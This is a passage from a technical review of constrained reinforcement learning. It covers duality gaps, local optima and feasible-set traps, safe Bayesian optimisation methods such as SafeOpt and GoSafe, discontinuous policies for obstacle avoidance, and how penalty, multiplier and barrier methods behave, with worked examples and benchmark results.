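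The average over training can still be correct. If the robot always takes the fast route in one iteration out of four, its average cost is 0.25. This is why the bounds from Ding and colleagues concern averages. Fatkhullin and colleagues criticise such guarantees because slack at some iterations can cancel out violations at others. It is possible that no single policy in the sequence is close to optimal. Averaging the network weights does not solve the problem either, because averaging two feasible sets of parameters can produce an infeasible one.

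A second difficulty is computing $g(\lambda)$. For each multiplier, the learner must solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which may have local optima of its own. Paternain and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes that the learner comes within a fixed error $\delta$ of the global maximum for every multiplier, so it is not evidence that Lagrangian training avoids local optima. They acknowledge that a zero gap does not make every problem solvable.

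Their experiment shows the effect of imperfect optimisation. An agent can cross a grid by a safe bridge or a shorter, unsafe one, and it must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the inner problem exactly, the gap effectively vanished. When a single policy gradient step replaced the algorithm, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. Grouping the grid squares so that the policy could not distinguish between squares in the same group widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

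For parameterised policies the theorem holds approximately. Suppose the class can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of $\epsilon$ in every state. If per-step rewards and costs are at most 1, the optimal dual value falls short of the best feasible return by at most

$$(1+\lambda_\epsilon)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a problem with a slightly tighter limit. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\lambda_\epsilon=2$, the shortfall is at most 3, out of a largest possible return of 100. Many networks for robot control do not meet the condition, as Paternain and colleagues point out, because they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of the action. Such a policy cannot represent an even choice between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

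### What a cost limit of zero takes away

If costs cannot be negative, no policy has a total cost below zero. When the limit is zero, no policy can therefore satisfy the constraint strictly, so Slater's condition fails.

The first loss is a bound on the multiplier. If some policy satisfies the constraint with a Slater margin of $\sigma$, Ding and colleagues show that the optimal multiplier is at most the difference in return between the best feasible policy and that policy, divided by $\sigma$. Their algorithm uses the margin to cap the multiplier, and the cap is undefined at $\sigma=0$. In a finite CMDP, linear programming theory still provides a finite multiplier and a zero gap, but we don't know in advance how large the multiplier must be. For the robot with a limit of zero, any $\lambda\ge2$ works. If the fast route caused an accident only once in 1,000 trips, the multiplier would have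 to be at least 2,000.

The approximate duality theorem also guarantees nothing here, because it relies on a slightly tighter limit and no policy can meet a limit below zero. For the same reason, a designer cannot tighten the limit during training to absorb small errors, which is how Ding and colleagues remove the remaining average violation from their guarantee. The proximal method from Fatkhullin and colleagues still works without Slater's condition, at the slower rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$ for smooth problems, but it guarantees a cost of at most $\varepsilon$, not zero.

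Losing Slater's condition does not in itself create local optima. If two policies have zero cost, so does any mixture of their occupancy measures, and the mixing argument still applies when every state is visited. But visiting every state is harder under a cost limit of zero, because if some episodes start inside a hazard, they incur cost whatever the robot does, and no policy is feasible.

Without full coverage, a zero limit can itself create a suboptimal local optimum. In the earlier example, the robot earns nothing at its dock. If it currently never sets out, but would take the fast route with probability $q = 0.5$ if it did, a limit of 0.25 allows it to start setting out at once and adjust its choice of route later. Under a limit of zero, setting out with any positive probability is infeasible until $q$ is exactly zero, and changing $q$ affects neither reward nor cost while the robot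 stays put. Every feasible policy nearby therefore earns nothing, so staying at the dock is a true local optimum, even though always setting out by the slow route would earn 1 at no cost.

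## Counterexamples: feasible regions and policy classes that trap a search

The robot at its dock gets stuck because it never visits the road. Poor local optima can also exist when training visits every state and every gradient is exact. The policy class may be too narrow, or the feasible set may be shaped so that no series of small improvements leads to a better optimum.

### One probability for two states

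*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example that needs no cost constraint. In each period, an agent in a left or right state chooses L or R, which determines its next state. The reward is -1 for staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and -2 for crossing in either direction. If the discount factor exceeds 1/2, the best policy chooses R in both states. The policy class has a single parameter $\theta$, the probability of choosing R in either state, so it contains the best policy at $\theta=1$.

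Take $\gamma=0.9$ and an agent that starts on the left. From the second period on, the agent is on the right with probability $\theta$, and its expected loss per period is

$$(1-\theta)^2+4\theta(1-\theta)=1+2\theta-3\theta^2.$$

The first period loses $1+\theta$ on average, so the total discounted loss is

$$\ell(\theta)=1+\theta+9\,(1+2\theta-3\theta^2)=10+19\theta-27\theta^2.$$

This rises from 10 at $\theta=0$ to 13.3 at $\theta=0.35$, then falls to 2 at $\theta=1$. Policy gradient started below 0.35 therefore moves to $\theta=0$ and stays there. An agent with a small $\theta$ that incurs 2 by crossing will almost certainly incur another 2 by coming straight back, because the same small $\theta$ applies on the right.

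Better coverage of the states does not help here, although it did for the robot at the dock. Starting half the episodes on the right reduces the slope of the loss at $\theta=0$ only from 19 to 17.5.

Bhandari and Russo trace the problem to policy improvement, which picks the best action in each state assuming the agent follows its current policy afterwards. At $\theta=0$, in the left state, staying loses 10 in total and crossing loses 11.9, so the improved policy still chooses L. In the right state, staying loses 9.9 and leaving loses 11, so it chooses R. No single $\theta$ gives L in one state and R in the other, so the improved policy is outside the class.

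A policy class is closed under policy improvement if improving a policy in the class never leads out of it. Bhandari and Russo prove that every stationary point in a closed class is a global optimum if the one-step problem has no poor stationary points of its own, the starting states cover the states the best policy visits, and some mild regularity conditions hold. Some closed classes don't contain every policy, such as linear controllers for linear systems with quadratic losses and threshold rules for deciding when to stop. Containing the optimal policy is not enough for this guarantee in general, but it is enough in problems with a fixed number of time steps if the policy can use separate parameters at each step and a weaker form of the one-step condition holds.

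A richer policy class removes this local optimum. If the policy has a separate probability for each state and some episodes start on the right, training first makes the agent more likely to stay on the right. Once that probability passes 0.70, crossing from the left also increases the expected return.

Random mixing also works if the agent mixes whole episodes. An agent that follows $\theta=1$ throughout an episode with probability $\alpha$, and $\theta=0$ otherwise, has an expected loss of $10-8\alpha$, which falls as soon as $\alpha$ rises above 0. But the learner needs a policy with $\theta$ above 0.70 to mix in, and local search never finds one. The parameter $\theta$ already randomises afresh at every step, and this creates the trap. Replacing a hard constraint with a soft penalty can't help either, since this example has no constraint.

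### A bent feasible set

In the two-dimensional example from Fatkhullin and colleagues, the constraint does create the trap. The task is to get as close as possible to the point $(0,2)$:

$$\min_x\;\sqrt{x_1^2+(x_2-2)^2}\quad\text{s.t.}\quad |x_1-0.5|+\big|\,2|x_1|-x_2-0.4\,\big|\le 0.8.$$

The feasible set is a single piece bent into a V, with a short left arm and a longer right arm. The left arm ends at a tip at $(-0.3,\,0.2)$, 1.82 from the target. Every feasible direction from the tip leads away from the target, so the tip is a local minimum. The global minimum is on the right arm, near $(0.5,\,1.5)$ by the paper's rounded figures. Calculating from the printed formulas gives $(0.55,\,1.45)$, where the distance is 0.78. To get from the tip to the global minimum without leaving the feasible set, a search has to pass through the bottom of the V, where the distance is at least 2.1.

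The variables $u_1=x_1-1$ and $u_2=2|x_1|-x_2-1$ turn the V into a diamond, which is convex, but they also make the previously convex distance function nonconvex. This is the failure of hidden convexity described earlier.

A soft penalty could take the search straight across the gap between the arms. Suppose the objective adds a charge of $\lambda$ per unit of violation, and a search that only ever moves downhill starts at the tip. Where it settles depends on $\lambda$:

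| Charge $\lambda$ | Where the search settles |
|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | At $(0,2)$, ignoring the constraint |
| 0.32 to 0.71 | Above the right arm, for example $(0.5,\,1.71)$ at $\lambda=0.5$ |
| 0.71 to 1.81 | Beyond the left arm, for example $(-0.72,\,1.04)$ at $\lambda=1$ |
| Above 1.81 | At the tip, without moving |

The best feasible point is the optimum of the penalised problem only when the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ exceeds 0.71, but a search with $\lambda$ fixed above 0.71 never reaches the side where that point lies. At $\lambda=1$, it leaves the tip and violates the constraint by 0.42, but still gets stuck. A search that starts at $\lambda=0.5$ and then raises it past 0.71 reaches the global minimum, whereas one that starts at $\lambda=1$ and raises it past 1.81 returns to the tip.

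Random mixing removes the trap if the constraint applies to averages. Choosing the global minimum with probability $\alpha$ and the tip otherwise keeps the expected violation at zero, and the expected distance falls steadily from 1.82 to 0.78 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. Averaging the coordinates of the two points instead gives a midpoint that violates the constraint by 0.55. The two coordinates already describe every available point, so the only richer class here is random choices among those points. As before, the learner must find the better point before it can mix it in.

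### Separate safe regions

The safe settings may also fall into separate regions with no safe path between them. This can happen when engineers tune a robot's controller on the real machine, where a single failure may damage it. Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 for such problems. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and chooses the next test based on the model's predictions and error margins.

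SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe. Let $l(a')$ be the lower confidence bound on the safety value of a setting $a'$ in the safe set, with zero as the threshold, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which safety can change between settings. SafeOpt adds a new setting $a$ to the safe set if

$$l(a')-L\,\lVert a-a'\rVert\ge 0.$$

SafeOpt tests whichever setting is most uncertain among those that might be optimal or might enlarge the safe set. The set grows outwards from the starting point and cannot cross a gap of unsafe settings. If the best setting is not within SafeOpt's reach at the start, it never will be, as *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) states in a proposition. In that case, the best setting in the starting region is a true local optimum.

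Some later methods drop the rate $L$ and rely on the statistical model alone. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, prove that these methods stay local as well. The usual models assume that the correlation between two settings fades with distance. Far from the data, the prediction returns to its default value with a wide error margin, so no setting there can be certified as safe with high confidence. In their worked example, with ten measurements and a required confidence of about 98 per cent, the search cannot certify any setting more than 0.563 away from the data, and the second safe region is more than 0.7 away. The proof holds however the method picks its next test.

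In *GoSafe* (2021), Baumann, Marco and colleagues get around the gap by watching each test while it runs. SafeOpt picks a setting and sees only the result, whereas a robot can abandon a bad setting before anything breaks. GoSafe works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state until it has explored the first region.
2. It varies the starting state as well, to learn from which states a known setting keeps the robot safe. These settings become backups.
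3. It tries settings outside the safe set. If the robot reaches the edge of the states with a known backup, GoSafe switches to the backup and marks the test as failed. If the run finishes without a switch, the new setting is safe, and GoSafe returns to the first stage to explore around it.

With high probability, GoSafe avoids every failure and comes within a chosen tolerance of the global optimum. The optimality guarantee requires that the best setting never takes the robot to the edge of the states GoSafe can learn to recover from. A best setting that briefly passes through unfamiliar states would trigger the backup every time, so GoSafe would never accept it. The method also needs a safe starting setting, safety values that vary smoothly, and known limits on how fast they change.

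Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, which is a pole hinged to a rotating arm. The pole falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. The algorithm tuned two feedback gains. After 20 tests in the first stage and 100 in the second, it began to search globally. It had to cut most of the global search tests short, but the pole never dropped. The algorithm eventually found a second safe region with a controller slightly better than the best one in the first region.

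Baumann and colleagues also ran expected improvement with constraints, a method that discourages likely violations but doesn't forbid them. It reached a similar optimum after 28 tests in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. Tolerating violations got the search to the better region much sooner, but the comparison is not quite even, because they gave this method a smoother model to speed up its exploration. The method also searches the whole range of settings rather than moving in small steps, so its success is weak evidence about whether a penalised policy gradient would cross the same gap.

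GoSafe's second stage becomes impractical when the robot's state has more than about three dimensions. Sukhija and colleagues replaced it in GoSafeOpt with a simpler source of backups. If a setting has completed a safe run, it is a valid backup for every state the robot passed through on that run, however the robot gets there. During a global test, the robot continues with the new setting only while some recorded state $x_s$ is close enough to its current state $x$:

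$$l(a_s)\ge L_x\big(\lVert x-x_s\rVert+\Xi\big).$$

Here $a_s$ is the backup setting for $x_s$, $L_x$ is the fastest rate at which safety can change with the state, and $\Xi$ is the furthest the robot can move between two measurements.

On a simulated robot arm with two settings to tune, a grid search confirmed that there was a safe region separate from the one where the search began. SafeOpt stayed in the first region and barely improved on its starting policy. GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best value on the grid, and 99.9 per cent of its tests were safe. In a harder simulation with four settings, GoSafeOpt had no unsafe tests. Expected improvement with constraints performed about as well there but averaged more than fifteen unsafe tests. GoSafeOpt also beat a SafeOpt variant on the real arm, in three runs of 50 tests each. But Sukhija and colleagues could not prove that the real task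 has separate safe regions, so the SafeOpt variant may only have been slower rather than trapped.

Other work since GoSafe has looked for ways to reach separate safe regions without a backup. Li and colleagues use data from a related task, such as a simulation, to build confidence in a distant region before the first real test there. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) accepts a setting if an optimistic estimate of its safety is high enough, which lets the search cover several regions. This gives only a weak guarantee, because by the paper's formula the guaranteed probability that a setting is safe cannot exceed one half while the estimate is optimistic. Many methods still stay in the region where they start. The guarantee in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers only the best setting reachable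 from the initial safe set, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the same limitation.

In a CMDP with a positive limit on average cost, random mixing connects separate regions, because the agent can use an untested, high-cost policy in a small share of episodes and remain feasible. GoSafe rules this out because it allows no failure in any run. Mixing two controller settings already known to be safe is harmless, but the difficulty is in finding the second one. A richer policy class can also help, because the gaps between regions disappear if the class contains every mixture of occupancy measures. The class of controllers with two gains contains very few of these mixtures.

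The backup method does not apply to every CMDP. Sukhija and colleagues restrict it to constraints on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to a wall. If the constraint limits total cost, the robot can be safe before and after the switch and still exceed the limit over the whole run. A limit of zero avoids this problem because it forbids every unsafe state.

### Safe behaviour that must jump

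A car can pass an obstacle in the middle of the road on either side. It should pass on the side where it starts, so the best action changes abruptly somewhere in the middle. A standard neural network policy is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the state changes the action as little as desired. For some starting position in the middle, the policy therefore chooses an action between the two manoeuvres and drives into the obstacle.

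A one-dimensional version shows how this creates a local optimum. Cars start at positions $y$ spread evenly between $-2$ and $1$, and the obstacle covers the interval between $-1$ and $1$. The policy chooses the position $z(y)$ at which each car passes, and the effort is $(z-y)^2$. To be safe, $z(y)$ must be at most $-1$ or at least $1$ for every start. A continuous function that takes values in both ranges must also take the values between them, so a safe continuous policy must send every car past on the same side.

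| Policy | Average effort |
|---|---|
| Every car passes on the right | 3.00 |
| Every car passes on the left | 0.89 |
| Each car takes the nearer side | 0.22 |

Passing on the right is a true local optimum in the class of continuous policies, which does not contain the best policy overall. Passing on the left is better, but any continuous path between the two goes through policies that crash some of the cars.

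*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) uses topology to prove this for general continuous systems. Suppose a continuous policy brings the car safely from every start to the goal region within a fixed time. Take any closed loop of states and times that the car can reach. Following the policy forward from each point moves the whole loop into the goal region. The loop avoids the obstacle because the trajectories are safe, and it stays unbroken because they vary continuously with their starting points. If the goal region has no holes, the loop can then shrink to a point.

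Suppose a car from one start passes the obstacle on the left and a car from another passes on the right. Joining their trajectories through the starting region at one end and the goal region at the other gives a loop around the obstacle. This loop cannot shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle, which contradicts the first step. A safe continuous policy must therefore take all cars past on the same side, even if the detour is long. Zou and colleagues prove that no continuous policy is feasible if the possible starts surround the obstacle.

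The theorem assumes that every car reaches the goal. Without this assumption, a continuous policy can be safe by braking in front of the obstacle, though it earns little if the reward is for reaching the goal.

Zou and colleagues' remedy is MUPO, a method which can learn discontinuous policies. The policy outputs several candidate actions, each with its own spread and probability of being chosen. When driving, the car takes the centre of the most probable candidate, so a tiny change of position can switch the steering from left to right. The researchers compared MUPO with SAC and DSAC, which learn continuous policies, on two simulated driving tasks, one with a stationary obstacle and one with an approaching vehicle.

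In the ordinary evaluation from random starts, MUPO and DSAC earned similar returns and both appeared safe. Zou and colleagues then started the car at the centre of the road and one centimetre to either side. MUPO switched sides and avoided the stationary obstacle, while the continuous DSAC policy broke the constraint. They repeated the comparison with a wheeled robot driving at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. The continuous policy avoided the obstacle from starts to the side but hit it from a central start, while MUPO avoided it from every start they tried.

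Random mixing solves only part of the problem. In the one-dimensional example, sending all cars left in a growing share of episodes steadily lowers the average effort from 3 to 0.89 without any crashes. Lowering it to 0.22 requires a richer policy class in which the choice of side can depend on where the car starts. Adding ordinary random noise to a continuous policy makes the problem worse near the centre, because the noise is centred on the obstacle.

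The conflict between continuity and safety is strongest when the constraint permits no unsafe events. If it allowed 1 per cent of cars to crash, a continuous policy could swing from left to right within a narrow band containing 1 per cent of the starts, and its average effort would still be about 0.22.

### How often such traps occur

A constructed example proves that a trap can exist, but its designer chose the numbers to produce one, and there is little evidence on how often similar traps hold back real training. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier reports of separate safe regions in linear control systems and of local optima in learning to walk on two legs. Sukhija and colleagues could confirm a separate region in simulation because two parameters are few enough to check on a grid. No one can do that for a neural network with thousands of parameters. The extra parameters might or might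 not join regions that look separate when only two can change.

A trap may also do little harm. The second region on the pendulum was only slightly better than the first. Zou and colleagues describe the conditions of their theorem as common in real control tasks, but they also report that only a minute fraction of starts led to violations, which they think is why earlier studies missed them. A robot that freezes on a benchmark may be in one of these traps, or it may have stalled even though it could reach a better safe policy, as CPO does in a small decision problem.

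## Analysis of penalties: when they cross an unsafe region and when they fail

In the V-shaped example, no fixed penalty, whatever its size, brought the search to the best feasible point, but a penalty that increased during the search did. The reason is easier to see in a problem with a single parameter, which also shows what multipliers and barriers do in the same situation.

### A one-parameter illustration

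The following problem is an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A parameter $x$ runs from 0 to 4 and the reward equals $x$. The cost is

$$c(x)=\begin{cases}1-4(x-1.5)^2 & 1\le x\le 2\\ 2(x-3) & x>3\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere,}\end{cases}$$

and the limit is zero. One can picture $x$ as the speed of a motor that shakes dangerously between 1 and 2 and overheats above 3. Speeds up to 1 and from 2 to 3 are feasible, and the best feasible speed is 3.

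A search that starts at 0, moves in small steps and must stay feasible will stop at $x=1$. This point is a local optimum of the constrained problem because any slightly higher speed breaks the limit.

With a soft penalty, the search instead climbs $x-\lambda c(x)$, where the weight $\lambda$ is fixed. Just above $x=1$ the cost rises by 4 per unit of $x$, so the search continues past $x=1$ only if $4\lambda<1$. Above $x=3$ the cost rises by 2 per unit, so the search stops at $x=3$ only if $2\lambda>1$.

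| Fixed weight $\lambda$ | Search from $x=0$ | Search from $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Runs on to 4 | Runs on to 4 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | Stops at 1 | Runs on to 4 |
| Above 1/2 | Stops at 1 | Stops at 3 |

With these slopes, no fixed weight takes the search from 0 to 3. If the cost above 3 rose by 8 per unit, any weight between 1/8 and 1/4 would be low enough to let the search cross the unsafe region and high enough to hold it at 3.

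With the original slopes, the weight has to change during the search. A search that starts with a weight of 0.2 crosses the unsafe region, and raising the weight to 0.6 afterwards brings it to $x=3$ from either side. But at a weight of 0.6, the penalised reward falls between $x=1$ and $x=1.29$ and rises from there to $x=3$, so raising the weight before the search has passed 1.29 sends it back to 1. The search also violates the constraint during training. The cost reaches 1 in the middle of the unsafe region, and it reaches 2 if the weight stays low until the search arrives at $x=4$.

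A quadratic penalty, $\mu c(x)^2$, has zero slope at the edge of the unsafe region, $x=1$, so the search always moves at least slightly past it. With $\mu$ below 0.32, the search crosses the region and settles at $3+1/(8\mu)$. For $\mu=0.3$ this is 3.42, where the cost is 0.83. Raising $\mu$ to 10 then moves it back to 3.01. A search that starts with $\mu=1$ gets stuck at 1.03, which is slightly infeasible and far from the best reward.

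This analysis assumes small steps. At a weight of 0.6, a step of 0.3 from just below $x=1$ lands near the 1.29 threshold, and a slightly longer one passes it. A hard constraint method could also jump from 1 to 2 if its trust region were wide enough and its cost predictions were accurate at that distance. CPO extrapolates the local slope, so it would predict a cost of 4 at $x=2$ and reject the step.

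### Multipliers that start at zero

A Lagrangian method raises the penalty weight, its multiplier, automatically, and in the illustration this can produce the schedule that works. If the multiplier starts at zero and the parameter at $x=0$, the multiplier stays at zero until the search enters the unsafe region, because the constraint cost is zero until then. The multiplier then begins to grow, and the search crosses the region only if it does so before the multiplier is large enough to turn it back.

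If the parameter and the multiplier use the same small step size, the search crosses the unsafe region. The multiplier is about 0.6 by the time the search leaves the region, which is enough to stop it at $x=3$. If the multiplier's step size is twice the parameter's, the multiplier rises too quickly, and the search turns back before the peak and returns to $x=1$. If the multiplier's step size is a tenth of the parameter's, the search crosses easily but continues to $x=4$ and stays there until the multiplier has passed 1/2. It still ends at $x=3$, but it violates the constraint for longer.

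With a constraint limit of zero, the multiplier never decreases, so the search stays at $x=1$ after a failed attempt to cross the unsafe region. With a limit of 0.1, the multiplier would decrease while the search was at $x=1$, and the search would start moving again once the multiplier fell below 1/4.

Slow multipliers have an obvious drawback, which *CSPO* (short for Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization) is designed to fix. While the multiplier lags behind, the policy is unsafe, and when the multiplier has overshot, the policy is too cautious. The method adds a correction to the multiplier whenever the policy breaks the limit, so the effective price is

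$$\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max\{0,g\}}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $g$ is the predicted excess of cost over the limit, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the violation that an update tries to remove, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. Where cost changes slowly with the policy, a larger price is needed to get back to safety, and the formula supplies it.

But quick recovery also makes the unsafe region harder to cross. The correction is strongest near the peak at $x=1.5$, where the cost is high and almost flat. By this formula, without the practical version's clipping and smoothing, $\alpha=1$ would stop the search at $x=1.38$ even with the multiplier at zero. The multiplier would then rise and push the search back. *CSPO* proves that the set of KKT points is the same with or without the correction, so the correction removes neither the best policy nor the poor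 KKT points. The paper's convergence result guarantees only an approximate KKT point.

### Barriers

A log barrier cannot work with a limit of zero. If the designer relaxes the limit to 0.1, the left-hand feasible piece ends at $x=1.026$, and the best feasible point is $x=3.05$.

A search that starts at 0 and climbs $x+\frac1t\log(0.1-c(x))$ never leaves the left-hand piece. With $t=100$ it stops at 1.016, and a larger $t$ only moves the stopping point closer to the edge. The search could cross the peak only if the barrier allowed a cost above 1. A designer could start with a limit that high and lower it later, but the search would then break the real limit while crossing, as it does under a rising penalty.

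Even on the right side, the barrier stops short, at $3.05-1/t$ for any $t$ above 20. Milosevic and colleagues call this the bias of barrier methods, and their method, C3PO, avoids it with a penalty that recedes as the policy approaches it. When a policy has a remaining budget of $b=d-J_c(\pi_k)$, an update pays

$$\kappa\,\max\{0,\;\Delta-\min(b,\,wb)\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the predicted increase in cost and $w$ lies between 0 and 1. They use $w=0.05$, so each update can spend a twentieth of what is left before it pays anything. With $w=1$ the charge becomes that of P3O, and it does so for every $w$ once the policy is over the limit.

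Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy that reaches the limit early in training may be more likely to end in a poor local optimum along it than one that stays in the interior for longer. In the illustration, a slower approach changes nothing because there is only one route. With thousands of parameters the route can matter, but they support the argument with a diagram and benchmark runs, and there is no theorem that a policy on the slower route avoids poor optima.

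### Mixing the two speeds

The local optimum at $x=1$ disappears if we can choose the motor's speed at random at the start of each run. If it runs at speed 3 with probability $\alpha$ and at speed 1 otherwise, the expected cost stays at zero and the expected reward is $1+2\alpha$, which rises as $\alpha$ increases from zero.

If a policy can randomise over speeds, its expected reward and cost are linear in the probabilities of the speeds, just as return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. A local search over these probabilities can then get from speed 1 to speed 3 with a fixed penalty weight. At $\lambda=0.6$, moving probability from 1 to 3 raises the penalised reward by 2 per unit of probability, and moving it from 3 to any other speed lowers the penalised reward. A local search over the speed $x$ alone gets stuck because it has to pass through the speeds in between.

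### What the exact penalty theorem guarantees

In the illustration, any weight above 1/2 makes $x=3$ the global maximum of $x-\lambda c(x)$. Penalties with this property are called exact, and a classical theorem gives a weight that is large enough. Milosevic and colleagues state it for a problem that maximises $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)\le d$, where $f$ is concave, $g$ is convex and Slater's condition holds. Let $x^*$ be a solution and $\lambda^*$ its multiplier. For every $\kappa>\lambda^*$, the constrained problem has the same solutions as the unconstrained problem of maximising

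$$P_\kappa(x)=f(x)-\kappa\max\{0,\,g(x)-d\}.$$

The proof takes one line. For any infeasible point $\bar x$,

$$P_\kappa(\bar x)=f(\bar x)-\kappa\,(g(\bar x)-d)\;<\;f(\bar x)-\lambda^*(g(\bar x)-d)\;\le\;f(x^*)-\lambda^*(g(x^*)-d)=P_\kappa(x^*).$$

The strict inequality holds because $\kappa$ exceeds $\lambda^*$ and the violation is positive. The next step holds because, by convexity, $x^*$ maximises the Lagrangian $f-\lambda^*(g-d)$ over all points, feasible or not. The final equality holds because the multiplier is zero unless the constraint is tight. Therefore no infeasible point can maximise $P_\kappa$, and $P_\kappa$ equals $f$ on feasible points.

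Zhang and colleagues claim the same result for P3O's updates, but they allow $\kappa$ to equal the multiplier, which is not quite enough. In the illustration, at a weight of exactly 1/2, every speed from 3 to 4 scores 3, so the penalised problem also has infeasible solutions.

More seriously, their proof uses the KKT conditions to infer that the optimum also optimises the Lagrangian, and this inference requires convexity. Suppose the motor's range ended at 1.9. The best feasible speed would then be 1, and a weight of 1/4 would balance reward against cost there. But with a weight of 0.3, the penalised score is 1.79 at a speed of 1.9 and 1 at a speed of 1. The penalty is exact only when the weight exceeds 2.5, ten times the local value.

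If the policy class contains every policy and Slater's condition holds, the zero duality gap provides the missing step. The convex theorem also applies to a simplified update in which predicted reward and cost are linear in the new policy's action probabilities, which is how Milosevic and colleagues use it. Neither argument extends to the weights of a neural network, where the same update is no longer convex.

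Even where the theorem holds, it compares global maxima, while gradient steps find local ones. In the illustration, the duality gap is zero and the penalty is exact for every weight above 1/2, but a search from $x=0$ with any of those weights still stops at $x=1$. Increasing the weight makes this worse, because each poor local optimum has a threshold weight at which the penalty starts to stop the search there, and a weight set high to ensure exactness is likely to exceed that threshold.

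Zhang and colleagues give a separate reason to keep the penalty weight $\kappa$ moderate. P3O estimates the penalty from states that the old policy visited, and the resulting worst-case error is proportional to $\kappa\sqrt\delta$, where $\delta$ is the divergence between the old and new policies. Doubling $\kappa$ therefore doubles the error bound if $\delta$ stays the same, and $\delta$ must shrink to a quarter to keep the bound unchanged.

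One version of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm multiplies the penalty weight $\kappa$ by a constant factor at every step, up to a cap, to find a sufficient weight when the multiplier is unknown. This resembles the schedule that crosses the unsafe region, but the increases happen within the search for a single new policy, which stops if the policy leaves the trust region. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed $\kappa$ also worked across tasks once they had rescaled the advantages to a standard range. Neither choice ensures that the weight stays low until the policy has crossed an unsafe region.

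### A penalty method that provably reaches the optimum

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* proves a stronger result for a quadratic penalty. Its method, Policy Gradient Penalty (PGP), trains an agent with no task reward to explore as widely as possible within a constraint. The objective is the entropy of the occupancy measure, which is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly over states and actions. With $F_1$ for the entropy and $F_2$ for the cost minus its limit, the method minimises

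$$-F_1(\theta)+\beta\max\{0,\,F_2(\theta)\}^2.$$

At each iteration, PGP runs a batch of trajectories and counts how often each state-action pair occurs. It then differentiates the objective with respect to these frequencies and uses the derivative for each pair as a pseudo-reward in a standard policy gradient step. Rarely visited pairs receive a high pseudo-reward, and high-cost pairs receive a low one when the policy is over the limit. Estimating the frequencies and the gradient from the same batch introduces a bias, which the paper bounds and reduces with larger batches.

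The guarantee applies to the last policy that training produces. In expectation, that policy's entropy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible value and its constraint violation is at most $\varepsilon$. The bounds from Ding and colleagues apply instead to averages over training.

Several conditions have to hold:

- The problem has finitely many states and actions, and the policy is a softmax of a smooth function of its parameters.
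- The map from parameters to occupancy measures has a local Lipschitz inverse, as in the earlier theorems, and small mixtures with the optimum stay within reach.
- The objective and constraint are smooth functions of the occupancy measure. Entropy itself is not smooth near zero, so the paper substitutes a slightly altered version.
- The duality gap is zero and a finite multiplier attains it.

The last condition is weaker than Slater's. For a linear cost constraint, one feasible policy is enough, so the theorem can apply with a cost limit of zero. Ordinary return would also meet the smoothness condition because it is linear in the occupancy measure.

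The sample complexity is of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ trajectories, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent comes from the weight. If the optimal multiplier is $\nu^*$, breaking the limit by $v$ can raise the objective by at most $\nu^*v$. A policy whose penalised score is within $\tilde\varepsilon$ of the best feasible value therefore satisfies

$$\beta v^2\le\nu^*v+\tilde\varepsilon,$$

and to force $v$ below $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ has to grow like $1/\varepsilon$. A large $\beta$ makes the objective more sharply curved. The proof sets $\tilde\varepsilon=1/\beta$, and training then needs about $\beta/\tilde\varepsilon$ iterations, or $\varepsilon^{-2}$, with about $\beta^2/\tilde\varepsilon^2$ trajectories in each, or $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Halving the error multiplies the total by 64.

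An exact penalty can use a fixed weight. With $\beta=\nu^*+1$, an optimality gap of $\varepsilon$ in the penalised objective implies a constraint violation of at most $\varepsilon$. For non-smooth hidden convex problems with exact gradients, the paper proves that an exact penalty takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ evaluations, while a quadratic penalty takes about $\varepsilon^{-6}$.

In practice, the weight $\beta$ needed much less careful tuning than the proof suggests. With a multiplier of 2 and a target error of 0.01, the proof gives a $\beta$ of about 1,300, but on a small grid with four unsafe holes, 0.005 was enough. Raising the weight to 100, a factor of 20,000, left the final entropy and cost almost unchanged but lengthened training from about 2,200 to 10,000 epochs. The weight needed depended on the scale of the cost. When the experimenters reduced the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, PGP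 needed a larger weight for similar results.

SafeCartpole is a harder test. A pole hangs from a cart, and exploring all its positions requires swinging it up without moving the cart outside a fixed stretch of track. The paper compared PGP with a tuned primal-dual method, PDPG, which learns a multiplier. It saved the policy at each of the last 500 epochs in five training runs and counted how many of these policies met each criterion:

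| Criterion | PGP | PDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Cost exceeds the limit by at most 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Cost exceeds the limit by at most 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| Pole swung up for more than 1 step | 87.2% | 59.5% |
| Pole swung up for more than 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

The theorem does not cover this task because the states and actions are continuous. The pattern was similar on the small grid, which has finitely many states. There, 92.4 per cent of late PGP policies exceeded the limit by at most 0.01, compared with 51.0 per cent for PDPG. The primal-dual policies kept oscillating around the limit.

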